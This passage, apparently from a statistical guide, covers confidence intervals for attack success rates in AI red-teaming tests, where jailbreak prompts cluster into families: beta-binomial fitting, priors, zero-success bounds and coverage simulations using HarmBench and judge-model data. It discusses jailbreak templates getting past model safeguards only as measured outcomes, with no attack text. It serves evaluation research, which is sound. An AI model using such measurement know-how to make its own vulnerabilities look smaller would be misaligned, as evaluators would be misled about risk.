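A's test has 500 attempts, but step 4 estimates the variance from only twenty numbers, the deviations of the family counts from their expected values. These deviations sum to zero, so any nineteen determine the last, leaving 19 degrees of freedom. More attempts per family would give a more precise estimate of each family's rate, but the variation between families would still be estimated from only twenty families.

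The t multiplier allows for error in the standard error itself. If the family counts were normally distributed, the estimated variance would have a relative standard error of √(2/19), or 32%. With five families, the figure would be 71% and the multiplier would rise to 2.776. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out a US government rule that estimates with fewer than 8 degrees of freedom go to review. With fewer than 8, the relative standard error of the variance is above 50%.

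In surveys, the degrees of freedom are usually the number of clusters minus the number of strata, the fixed groups from which the survey draws its clusters. If A's benchmark always contained five families from each of four hazard categories, and the evaluator measured variation only within categories, the test would have 20 − 4 = 16 degrees of freedom.

The t multiplier is exact only for normally distributed data. The t distribution requires the estimated variance to be independent of the estimated rate, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is not true of yes-or-no outcomes. A's family counts are also strongly skewed, with eight at zero and one at 13. A sample that misses the vulnerable families will have a low rate and a small standard error. The t interval is therefore an approximation too, though a better one than the normal interval.

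### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. For the beta-binomial model, the logarithm of that probability, leaving out terms that do not depend on the parameters, is

ℓ(α, β) = Σᵢ [ Σ ln(α + r) + Σ ln(β + r) − Σ ln(α + β + r) ]

In the first inner sum, r runs from 0 to xᵢ − 1, in the second from 0 to mᵢ − xᵢ − 1, and in the third from 0 to mᵢ − 1. Each term corresponds to a draw from the urn described earlier. If the judge uses three or more labels, each label gets its own α and sum, and the last sum uses the total α₀.

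A standard optimizer can find the maximum. Lesnoff and Lancelot's R function *betabin* does this with ρ restricted to positive values. For A, the estimates are α = 0.42 and β = 3.19, which give a mean of 11.7% and a ρ of 0.217. The mean is not exactly 12% because the likelihood also depends on the shape of the distribution, including the number of families with no successes.

Feng and colleagues advise against fitting a Beta distribution to the twenty families' observed rates, because doing so treats noisy rates as exact. For A the fit would fail, since the Beta log-likelihood contains the logarithm of every rate and eight of the rates are zero.

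The curvature of ℓ at its maximum gives the standard errors, and Feng and colleagues publish the necessary second derivatives. For A, the standard error of the mean is 3.5 points, so the Wald interval is 4.7% to 18.6%.

A profile-likelihood interval does not assume that the uncertainty is symmetric. For each possible mean, the evaluator finds the best-fitting ρ and records ℓ there. The 95% interval contains every mean for which this ℓ is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For A the interval runs from 6.3% to 21.2%. It extends further above the estimate than below because the best-fitting ρ changes with the mean. At a mean of 21%, the best-fitting ρ is 0.35, and with clustering that strong, a high average rate is still compatible with many empty families.

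Tripathi and colleagues offer a simpler way to get α and β. Let u be the average count and v the average of x(x − 1) divided by u. For families of m attempts,

α = u(m − 1 − v) / [m(v − u) + u]

β = (m − u)(m − 1 − v) / [m(v − u) + u]

For A, u is 3 and v is 6.87, which gives α = 0.52, β = 3.78 and ρ = 0.189. Tripathi and colleagues measured this estimator's large-sample efficiency relative to maximum likelihood. It was 83% for families of ten with a mean of 10% and about as much clustering as A. They did not tabulate families as large as 25. An evaluator can use the estimates of α and β as a starting point for the optimizer.

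### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for the mean rate, here called θ, and another for the concentration d, which is α + β. Bowyer and colleagues make every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and give d a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which is the exponential distribution with mean 1. They then compute the interval by importance sampling:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs (θ, d) from the priors.
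2. For each pair, set α = dθ and β = d(1 − θ), compute the beta-binomial probability of every family's count, and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the pair's weight.
3. Draw a new sample of θ values from the 10,000, with replacement, choosing each in proportion to its weight.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new sample.

Resampling the pairs by weight turns draws from the prior into draws from the posterior, because pairs that explain the data well appear more often. Products of many small probabilities can underflow to zero, so Bowyer and colleagues add logarithms and subtract the largest total before converting back. Their largest model took about 200 milliseconds. With data like A's, most pairs get almost no weight, so drawing more than 10,000 pairs is worthwhile.

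For A, this model gives a posterior mean of about 15% and a 95% interval from about 8% to 26%, noticeably higher than the other intervals. This is largely due to the prior on d. Since ρ = 1/(1 + d), a Gamma(1, 1) prior puts 63% probability on values of ρ above 0.5 and only 2% on values below 0.2. By using this prior, the evaluator in effect assumes that clustering is very strong, and strong clustering makes A's eight empty families compatible with a higher average rate.

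A uniform prior on ρ would be a weaker assumption. The evaluator would draw ρ uniformly between 0 and 1 in the first step and set d = 1/ρ − 1. A's interval then runs from about 7% to 24%, with a posterior mean of about 14%. This interval is still higher than the likelihood intervals, partly because the uniform prior on θ gives an average success rate of 50% the same density as one of 5%.

| Method for model A | Estimate | 95% interval |
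|---|---:|---:|
| Binomial (Wald) | 12.0% | 9.2% to 14.8% |
| Spread of family counts, normal multiplier | 12.0% | 5.1% to 18.9% |
| Spread of family counts, t multiplier | 12.0% | 4.7% to 19.3% |
| Wilson with effective sample size | 12.0% | 6.7% to 20.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, Wald | 11.7% | 4.7% to 18.6% |
| Maximum likelihood, profile | 11.7% | 6.3% to 21.2% |
| Bayesian, Gamma(1, 1) prior on d | 15% | 8% to 26% |
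| Bayesian, uniform prior on ρ | 14% | 7% to 24% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested their clustered method with a wrong prior only for θ. They drew the true θ from other distributions, or fixed it, but still drew d from the Gamma distribution that the analysis assumed. Their results therefore don't show how the method performs when real clustering is much weaker than the prior implies. An evaluator with twenty families should run the analysis under at least two priors for ρ and publish all the results. Adding families reduces the prior's influence much more than adding attempts within the same families.

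### Families of unequal size

A's families all have 25 attempts, so its overall rate equals the average of its family rates. The two can differ when family sizes vary. Suppose the evaluators had written 100 variants for family 20, and the attack had succeeded at the same rate, 52 times in 100. Pooling all the attempts would then give 99 successes in 575, or 17.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. The average of the twenty family rates would still be 12.0%.

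A likelihood-based estimate usually falls between the two. VSNi, the company behind the statistics package Genstat, documents a method from 1982 by D. A. Williams that divides each family's weight by its design effect. A family of m attempts then has weight

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Each family's weight is its size m when ρ is 0, which pools the attempts, and all families have the same weight when ρ is 1. With ρ = 0.2, a family of 100 has only 1.1 times the weight of a family of 25, and the estimate in the example is 12.2%. The full beta-binomial likelihood behaves similarly, but its weights are not fixed.

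Pooling also increases the standard error. In the example, the formula in step 4 gives 6.8 points for the pooled rate, compared with 3.5 for the average of the family rates, because one family supplies more than half of the successes.

These weightings estimate different things if attacks succeed more often in larger families, which is likely in attack benchmarks because they often grow around known weaknesses. The average of the family rates estimates the success rate in a family chosen at random. The pooled rate weights each family by its number of variants, which makes sense only if those numbers reflect how often such prompts occur in use. The likelihood method assumes that a family's size is unrelated to its success rate, so when the two are related, it is unclear what the method estimates. An evaluator should choose the weighting before seeing the results.

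The choice can change results substantially in real data. Llewellyn and colleagues tested two small language models with prompts designed to elicit terminal control codes. When they weighted every prompt equally, the success rate was 31% for Mamba-2.8B and 21% for Pythia-2.8B. When they inferred clusters from the wording and weighted the clusters equally, the rates were 26% and 24%. With human-labeled clusters, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order of the models. Their intervals describe the average over the clusters tested and do not include the variation that new clusters would add.

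### When ρ is poorly estimated

The three estimates of A's ρ (0.189, 0.198 and 0.217) are close only because they use the same twenty families. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is about 0.08, so a rough 95% interval for ρ is 0.06 to 0.38. The design effect then ranges from 2.4 to 10. Saha and colleagues mention a similar range for ρ, 0.06 to 0.40, from a study of lung disease among siblings. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise with few groups and recommends publishing a confidence interval for ρ.

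A very large data set removes most of this uncertainty. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) fits the beta-binomial to the sexes of children in eight-child families from 19th-century Saxony. The method of moments, maximum likelihood and a third method gave similar results. The estimated standard deviation of the probability across families was 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.058. This implies a ρ of only about 0.012, so the clustering is much weaker than A's but still well estimated.

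Simulations by Feng and colleagues show why adding families helps more than adding attempts here. They set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives a ρ of about 0.19, and generated results for 159 harmful requests. The estimates of α and β were nearly as precise with 50 attempts per request as with 1,000, but adding requests continued to improve them. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of families, so halving it for A would take about 80 families.

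An imprecise estimate of ρ affects the interval less in a large test. *Asymptotic properties of moment estimators for overdispersed counts and proportions* (1986) shows that in large samples, estimating the overdispersion does not change the covariance of the estimated mean parameters. With twenty families or fewer, an evaluator cannot rely on this result.

With few families, the estimate of ρ is also more likely to be zero or negative by chance. Suppose the true ρ is 0.05 and the test has five families of 25, so the design effect is 2.2. Under a normal approximation, analysis of variance gives a zero or negative estimate about one time in five. With twenty families, this happens less than 2% of the time. An evaluator who then sets ρ to zero gets the binomial interval back, even though the data contain too little information to justify it.

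A negative estimate of ρ would make the corrected interval narrower than the binomial one. Saha and colleagues allowed negative estimates in their simulations, down to a limit set by the largest cluster. The more cautious standard that Parker and colleagues describe caps the effective sample size at the actual sample size. A Bayesian interval doesn't jump to the binomial result, because it averages over all values of ρ that the data allow. If the estimate is zero in a small test, it is safer to also report the interval under a plausible positive ρ.

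### No successes in 500 attempts

A test in which no attack succeeds contains no information about clustering. Both mean squares in the analysis of variance are zero, so the formula for ρ gives zero divided by zero. Maximum likelihood can't estimate ρ either, because a success rate of zero fits the data perfectly whatever the value of ρ. The formula in step 4 gives a standard error of zero.

An evaluator can still put an upper bound on the true rate. If the 500 attempts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ equals 5%, or about 0.6%. If all attempts within a family would have had the same outcome, each of the twenty families counts only once, and the bound is the rate at which (1 − p)²⁰ equals 5%, or about 14%. Depending on the assumption, the same data give bounds that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

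The beta-binomial model gives values in between for any assumed ρ. Setting k = 0 in its formula gives B(α, β + m)/B(α, β), the probability that a family of m attempts has no success. The twentieth power of this is the probability that all 20 families have no success, and the bound is the mean rate at which that probability equals 5%.

| Assumed ρ | 95% upper bound, 0 of 500 in 20 families |
|---:|---:|
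| 0 (independent attempts) | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 7.9% |
| 1 (one outcome per family) | 13.9% |

Even when ρ is known, the bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. At a ρ of 0.2, the beta-binomial bound is 1.8%. Under the alternative model from the previous section, in which a fifth of families give the same outcome every time, it is 0.8%. An evaluator who put the effective sample size of 86 into the binomial formula would get 3.4%.

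Parker and colleagues explain that the effective sample size is undefined when there are no events, so government statisticians follow a fixed rule: they use the actual sample size and send the estimate for review. For a safety test, this calculation gives the most optimistic bound, so a report that copied it without the review would claim too much.

A prior supplies the missing information about ρ, but the upper bound then depends heavily on the prior. With Bowyer and colleagues' priors, the 95% upper bound for 0 of 500 is about 8%, because the Gamma(1, 1) prior favors strong clustering. Fixing ρ at 0.2 and keeping the uniform prior on the mean lowers the bound to about 1.8%. The evaluator cannot tell from any result of the test itself which assumption is better.

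Pilot data are a firmer basis for choosing ρ. The evaluators could run the same families against an older or weaker model that sometimes fails, and estimate ρ from those counts. Using that estimate for the new model assumes that clustering is similar in both, so a range of values is safer than a single one. For twenty families with no successes, the range of ρ in Feng and colleagues' data, 0.06 to 0.63, gives upper bounds from about 1.0% to 5.2%.

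Adding new families would directly reduce the dependence on ρ. Even if each family counted as a single observation, 299 families with no successes would bring the bound below 1%, and one attempt per family would be enough.

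## Do the corrected intervals cover the true rate?

The corrected intervals for model A have lower limits from 4.7% to 8% and upper limits from 18.6% to 26%, and researchers can't tell from A's data alone which method to trust. To measure coverage, they have to repeat the test many times in a setting where they know the true rate. In a simulation, they choose the rate and generate family counts from a probability model. With a large pool of real results, they can treat the score on the whole pool as the true rate and draw many small tests from the pool.

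### Simulations from the fitted model

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions on the same scale as independent ones, drawing each cluster's success probability from a Beta distribution around the true rate. Only the Bayesian interval from the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. Clustered standard errors, the correction Miller recommends, did not give correct coverage in these small data sets.

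As with independent questions, the design gave the Bayesian interval an advantage, because the data came from the same model and priors that the analysis used. The result confirms that the computation works and that the other methods fail on such data, but it doesn't show how the Bayesian interval performs on data from a different source.

In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true rates from distributions centered on 50%, 83% and 17%. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 data sets for each. The clustered Bayesian interval stayed close to its intended coverage throughout, while the other methods tended to have too little coverage in small samples. The runs centered on 17% are the most relevant here because A and B have rates of 12% and 18%.

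All these runs still used Beta-distributed clusters and the same Gamma distribution for d, which gives a median ρ of 0.59, about three times A's. They therefore don't test the method on much weaker clustering.

With many families, a normal interval with a clustered standard error also works, and it is much simpler. In the simulations that Zhou and colleagues matched to three real models, with 99 problems each, this interval covered the rate for new problems 94.7%, 92.7% and 94.9% of the time. Coverage was lowest for the model whose pass rate, 81%, was furthest from 50%. The much lower coverage reported earlier for the pooled binomial interval was close to what the design effect predicts.

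### Few families and low rates

Safety tests often have far fewer than 99 families, so the choice between the normal and t multipliers matters more. The table shows how much coverage the normal multiplier loses if family results are normally distributed and families are of equal size:

| Families | Coverage with a multiplier of 1.96 | Multiplier needed for 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 85.5% | 3.18 |
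| 5 | 87.8% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 100 | 94.7% | 1.98 |

Medical simulations show similar losses of coverage. *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* simulated trials in which patients at the same center had correlated outcomes (ρ = 0.08). Uncorrected cluster-robust intervals covered the true relative risk 85% to 87% of the time with four centers, and about 92% of the time with ten centers of 50 patients each. A small-sample correction restored good coverage in most scenarios.

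A beta-binomial model needs a similar allowance. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* tested such models on meta-analyses, where each study is a cluster. It recommends two of them for three or four studies, if the interval uses a t distribution with 2K − 2 degrees of freedom for K studies. With only two studies, every method gave very wide intervals and had little power to detect a difference, so it recommends none for that case. An evaluator who treats two or three broad attack types as the families has about as few clusters and faces much the same problem.

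Saha and colleagues simulated single rates, which are closer to an attack success rate. They compared their fifteen intervals in 180 settings, each with 10,000 beta-binomial data sets. The settings had 19 to 100 clusters, true rates from 5% to 50%, and ρ at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Median coverage was close to 95% for most methods. It was above 96% for a Clopper-Pearson interval based on the effective sample size, and below 94% for an interval that omits the factor K/(K − 1) from the variance. Miller's clustered standard error omits the same factor, so an evaluator with few families should put it back. Saha and colleagues also describe an earlier beta-binomial interval, by Kim and Lee, that had serious undercoverage with few clusters.

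Medians can hide poor results in particular settings. Saha and Miller, in *On Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, reported coverage for each setting. The table shows some of their results for the beta-binomial maximum likelihood interval and for a Wald interval adjusted for clustering.

| True rate | ρ | Likelihood, 19 clusters | Wald, 19 clusters | Likelihood, 73 clusters | Wald, 73 clusters |
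|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.5 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 99.1% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 90.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 95.4% |

Even though the data came from the beta-binomial model, the likelihood interval covered the true rate only about 90% to 92% of the time when that rate was 15% or 20% and ρ was 0.5. Increasing the number of clusters from 19 to 73 barely improved its coverage. The simpler Wald interval did better in those settings.

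The high coverage at low rates is doubtful. Suppose the 19 clusters had the sizes that Saha and colleagues list, from 1 to 12 members. With a true rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.5, about 9% of data sets would contain no successes. An ordinary Wald interval for those data sets runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate, so its coverage could not exceed about 91%. The published 96.2% is possible only if the simulation dropped or adjusted those data sets. Safety evaluators most need reliable figures at low rates, and they should not accept these without question.

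A separate calculation for a test like A's is less favorable. In the beta-binomial model with a mean of 12%, a ρ of 0.2 and 25 attempts per family, the family counts have a skewness of about 1.7 (a symmetric distribution has zero). An Edgeworth expansion, a standard approximation that accounts for skewness, gives coverage of about 92% for the t interval and 90% for the normal interval with 20 families. With 80 families, the t interval would reach about 94%. Most intervals that miss the true rate would lie entirely below it, because their samples contain few vulnerable families. The remaining error therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is.

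None of these simulations generates clusters from one distribution and fits another. The alternative described earlier, in which a share ρ of families give the same outcome on every attempt, provides a rough check. With a mean of 12% and a ρ of 0.2, 2.4% of families would succeed every time, and 62% of tests with twenty families would include none of them. In those tests, the counts look almost binomial, the average rate is about 10%, and roughly a quarter of the t intervals end below 12%. Overall coverage would be about 85%. The t interval doesn't use the Beta distribution, but it can't account for a rare, very vulnerable kind of family that is missing from the test.

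### Tests on real benchmark results

Qiu drew small tests from real results to avoid having to choose a simulation model. For GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark of templated math questions, the pool held one small math model's answers to 20 versions of each of 250 templates. Every test had 100 problems, but Qiu varied the number of templates they came from. An interval counted as correct if it contained the model's score on the whole pool.

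| Templates × versions | Ordinary interval | Bootstrap over templates |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the true spread of scores more than tripled from the first row to the last. Resampling whole templates corrected most of the error with twenty templates, but less with ten.

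Qiu's preferred correction uses a ρ estimated from separate data, in this case the 0.74 reported earlier, which came from a pilot on 15 of the original questions. Qiu multiplied the width of each ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. On the questions not used in the pilot, the widened intervals covered the pool score 93% to 98% of the time across the three concentrated designs.

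Outside data helped more on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks from 12 repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, a bootstrap over repositories covered the full score 53% of the time. With all 40 from one repository, it never did, because every resample contained only that repository. Intervals widened using a ρ estimated from ten earlier submissions covered it 94% to 95% of the time, even with a single repository. Using three earlier submissions worked almost as well.

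This is good evidence for multiplying the binomial variance by the design effect. It doesn't test the Dirichlet-multinomial or beta-binomial model, because Qiu estimated ρ by analysis of variance without fitting a distribution to the counts.

The correction worked less well for pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The widened intervals covered the true rate 85% of the time with twenty templates and 76% with ten. Pilot estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions the pilot included. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%. Qiu suggests that the pilot may have been too small for such a score, or that the simple design effect omits something that matters more for pass@16, but could not separate the two explanations. Safety researchers report the same kind of score when they count an attack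 as successful if any of several attempts works, so a correction tested only on single attempts may not work for their results.

Pilot size mattered less for single attempts. Using six pilot questions instead of 15 lowered coverage in the ten-template design only from 93% to 90%. Qiu also found that the correction can look better than it is when versions of the same original question appear in both the pilot and the test. The first version of the analysis allowed this overlap, although it kept templates separate. Removing the overlap lowered pass@16 coverage in the ten-template design from 80% to 76%, though part of the drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions in the pilot. A safety benchmark that rewrites a set of seed prompts likewise needs to keep all versions of each seed in either the pilot or the test.

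### Planning a test from earlier results

The same estimates can help an evaluator choose a design in advance. In Qiu's example, a team has 100 problems and wants the score's standard deviation to be at most 4 points. The pilot predicted 2.6, 3.9, 6.4 and 9.1 points for the four designs, so the team could use 50 templates with two versions each. The measured values on held-out questions were 2.6, 3.9, 6.5 and 9.1. If only 20 templates were available, doubling the versions per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only 2%.

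These predictions account for the limited number of templates, as described earlier. Leaving out the same adjustment on SWE-bench made the predicted increase in spread 25% to 35% too high, because the designs sampled a large share of the eligible repositories.

To reduce model A's standard error for new families from 3.5 points to 2, the evaluators would need 61 families of 25 attempts each, or 1,525 attempts in all, given A's estimated ρ. With five attempts per family, they would need 95 families but only 475 attempts, fewer than the 500 they already made.

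Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, while one full evaluation took 1,600, so a pilot is worth running when many tests can use the same estimate, but not to plan a single test. An estimate from earlier results on the same benchmark needs no extra calls, but because ρ differs between models, Qiu's SWE-bench predictions hold only for a typical submission.

### Repeated ratings by a judge model

The fullest test of a beta-binomial fit on real data uses models as judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models decide whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer. The items came from VerifyBench and its harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, so there were 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Here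 a family is one item, and its attempts are the ten ratings.

Zhang and Martinez fitted the statistical model twice, once with binomial counts and once with beta-binomial counts. Both versions used only the ratings to estimate how many responses were correct and how often the judge made each kind of mistake. Zhang and Martinez then checked whether the 95% intervals contained the values computed from human labels, which existed for every item.

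| Quantity | Benchmark | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Share of correct responses | VerifyBench | 61.9% | 90.5% |
| Share of correct responses | VerifyBench-Hard | 52.4% | 90.5% |
| False acceptance rate | VerifyBench | 0% | 90.5% |
| False acceptance rate | VerifyBench-Hard | 0% | 57.1% |
| False rejection rate | VerifyBench | 23.8% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | VerifyBench-Hard | 0% | 66.7% |

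The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts. The binomial interval did not contain the true rate in any of the 42 settings. A judge often gives an item the same rating all ten times, even when that rating is wrong. Under the binomial model, this consistency implies accuracy. The model underestimated the judges' total error rate in every setting, by a median of 31 points.

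The beta-binomial version covered the true rate much more often, but largely because its intervals were very wide. On VerifyBench, its average interval for the false acceptance rate spanned 53 percentage points, compared with 4 for the binomial version. An interval that covers half the possible range reflects the uncertainty but is not very informative. The 90.5% coverage figure is also imprecise, since it represents 19 of 21 settings, all based on the same 150 items.

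Most of the failures on VerifyBench-Hard occurred where judges accepted incorrect responses more often than correct ones. Without labels, the model has to assume the opposite to tell the two apart. The assumption was wrong in seven settings, all without the reference answer. These settings account for seven of the nine missed intervals for false acceptance and all seven for false rejection. The other two false acceptance misses came from the smallest judge, which could barely tell correct from incorrect responses.

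Zhang and Martinez also simulated data from their own beta-binomial model, with 250 items and ten ratings each. They used maximum likelihood here instead of the Bayesian fit. Coverage for the total error rate fell sharply as the ratings became more correlated:

| ρ | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 36% |

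Even the correct model failed at high correlations, because ten nearly identical ratings carry little more information than one, and a single rating can't separate the judge's mistakes from the true mix of responses. This problem affects an interval for an attack success rate only if the evaluator wants to correct for the judge's errors instead of accepting its labels as given. In that case, a few human labels help a great deal. In a second simulation, with ρ at 0.5, revealing the true labels of 50 out of 500 items raised coverage for the share of correct responses from 32–67% to 94–95%.

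Zhang and Martinez leave to future work the extension to three or more labels, which would use the Dirichlet-multinomial. To estimate the rate of one label, an evaluator can merge the others into a single category, and the beta-binomial results apply. The results above do not measure the coverage of joint intervals for several labels, such as compliance, partial compliance and refusal.

### From capability benchmarks to safety prompts

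The evidence from math and programming that binomial intervals are too narrow also applies well to safety. How far their coverage falls short depends on the size of the families and on ρ, whatever the prompts are about. Coverage is also the same whether a success is a solved problem or a harmful answer, so a test of a model that solves 95% of problems also applies to an attack that works 5% of the time.

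The corrected intervals may cover the true rate less often on safety prompts. Many safety rates are below 5%, and the lower the rate, the more the result depends on a few vulnerable families. The most extreme fixed rate that Bowyer and colleagues used was 95%. In Qiu's data, the tests were drawn at random from a known pool, but evaluators seldom choose attack families at random.

A pilot estimate of ρ may also transfer less well between models. Developers train new models against known attacks, which can make one family of attacks fail completely and leave another unchanged. The clustering can then differ greatly from the previous model's, even on the same prompts. Qiu's SWE-bench results cover many systems on the same tasks, but nobody had trained those systems to fail on particular repositories. An evaluator who takes ρ from an older model should check it against the new model's counts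 whenever there are enough successes.

Qiu's method could test coverage directly on a large enough set of safety results. For repeated attempts, Feng and colleagues' HarmBench data would be suitable. A researcher could draw 20 requests at random with 25 attempts on each, compute the corrected interval, and check whether it contains the rate over all 159 requests. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of intervals that contain that rate would estimate the coverage, though it would be slightly too high because the draws come from a finite list. Testing coverage for families that share a template would require results from a safety benchmark with a hundred or more templates.

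## Where the model's assumptions fail, and what other methods do

Most of the simulations that support the beta-binomial model used data generated from that same model. Real prompt families can depart from it in several ways. When they do, an interval for the average success rate is often still usable, but a joint analysis of several outcomes or a forecast of rare results is less reliable.

### Partial and full compliance that rise together

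The Dirichlet-multinomial uses one ρ for every outcome and always makes the counts of two outcomes negatively correlated. In jailbreak tests, the counts of two outcomes could easily be positively correlated, because a template that gets past a model's safeguards may produce both outcomes, while a template that the safeguards catch produces neither.

Suppose the chance that an answer complies fully or partly varies between families, with a mean of 24% and a ρ of 0.2, and that in every family half of the compliant answers are full. The average rates are the same as in the earlier three-label case (12% comply, 12% partly comply, 76% refuse), but the counts are distributed differently.

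| In families of 25 attempts | Dirichlet-multinomial | Half of compliance always full |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance of refusals | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Variance of full compliance | 15.3 | 8.1 |
| Covariance of full and partial compliance | −2.1 | +5.1 |
| ρ for full compliance | 0.2 | 0.086 |

No single ρ fits these data. An evaluator who estimated ρ as 0.2 from the refusals and applied it to full compliance would report a standard error of 3.5 points for twenty families, when the correct figure is 2.5. The gap would be much smaller for a score that counts partial compliance as half, with a reported standard error of 3.7 points and a correct one of 3.5.

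The easiest remedy is to analyze one outcome at a time and merge the others, so that each outcome gets its own beta-binomial with its own ρ. An evaluator who needs all the outcomes together can fit two beta-binomials, one for refusal versus any compliance and one for full versus partial compliance among the compliant answers. This allows the counts of full and partial compliance to be positively correlated.

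A model for ordered outcomes also allows this. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) fitted one to 52,272 ratings of how harmful four models' responses were, on a scale from 1 to 5. In such a model, each prompt shifts a hidden severity score up or down, and fixed cutoffs divide the score into ratings. The shifts are measured in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. With the three labels above, suppose a typical prompt draws full compliance 12% of the time, partial compliance 12% and refusal 76%. A prompt one unit more vulnerable would draw full compliance 27% of the time and partial compliance 19%, so both rise. The model assumes that a prompt shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every cutoff. A template that often draws vague, partial help but never full instructions would violate this assumption.

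### Families that a model nearly always or nearly never refuses

A Beta distribution has peaks at both 0 and 1 only if α and β are both below 1. With an average success rate of 12%, that requires a ρ above 0.47. At model A's ρ of about 0.2, the curve falls steadily from 0 to 1, so it fits poorly if the model refuses almost everything but two or three attack templates always work. A Beta distribution also can't give any family a success rate of exactly zero.

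Feng and colleagues checked how well the fitted model matched the observed counts for their 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge on 159 HarmBench requests. They used chi-squared tests to compare the counts with data simulated from the model, then combined the p-values. Nine combinations passed at the 5% level. One was marginal, with a combined p-value of 0.032, and two failed, with values of 0.007 and below 0.001. They attributed the three misfits to borderline p-values or to an excess of requests on which attacks succeeded almost always or almost never.

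In all three cases, the same attack on the same model passed the check when the other judge labeled the responses. The shape of the distribution therefore depends partly on the judge. The p-values are also rough, because the usual way of combining them assumes independent tests, and these tests used the same counts. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the Beta shape is right, because 159 requests contain few examples of the extremes, and twenty families contain even fewer.

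The poor fit had little effect on the forecasts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would break within 1,000 attempts. In the two cases where the fit failed, their predictions were off by 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points. Their preferred method starts from the share already broken after 100 attempts and uses the fitted α only to extrapolate, so it partly corrects for a wrong shape.

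For requests that an attack can never break, they suggest adding a point mass at zero. A share π of requests has a success probability of zero, and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The probability of no success in m attempts becomes

π + (1 − π) · B(α, β + m) / B(α, β)

Under the plain Beta model, every request eventually breaks, whereas with the point mass the share of broken requests levels off at 1 − π. The two are hard to distinguish in short tests, because a family with no successes in 25 attempts might be unbreakable or might have a success rate of 1%. Model A has eight families with no successes, and a beta-binomial without a point mass predicts about seven.

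### Runs within prompts within families

Evaluators often write several prompts per family and run each one several times. Outcomes from two runs of the same prompt are more alike than outcomes from two different prompts in the same family, but the Dirichlet-multinomial gives both pairs the same correlation.

Suppose the success rate is 12%, and that 10% of the variance in outcomes lies between families, 40% between prompts in the same family, and 50% between runs of the same prompt. The variance of the overall rate is then

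Var(p̂) = p(1 − p) · [0.1/families + 0.4/prompts + 0.5/attempts]

where each denominator is the total number in the test. The table applies this to three tests with 500 attempts each.

| Families | Prompts per family | Runs per prompt | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 25 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 1.7 points |

A beta-binomial fitted to the family totals of the first test would estimate a ρ of about 0.17. This is the average of 0.5 for pairs of runs from one prompt and 0.1 for pairs from different prompts, weighted by the number of pairs. This estimate gives the correct standard error for the first test. But if the evaluator used it to plan the second test, it would again predict a standard error of 3.2 points, because a single ρ can't reflect that new prompts add more information than new runs of the same prompts.

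Choosing the wrong level of clustering is a worse mistake. If the evaluator treated the 100 prompts in the first test as independent families, the standard error would be 2.5 points, which is too small because it ignores the similarity between prompts in the same family. An interval for new families has to use the highest level of clustering, regardless of any clustering at lower levels.

### Families that are related or have no labels

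The model also assumes that the evaluator has grouped the prompts correctly and that the groups are independent. Siska et al. (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found non-random correlations in language models' performance across a benchmark's prompts. Similarity in meaning between prompts explained part of the correlations, as did weaknesses that the models share. Accounting for the correlations could change how models rank on major benchmarks. Two jailbreak templates with no wording in common might likewise exploit the same weakness.

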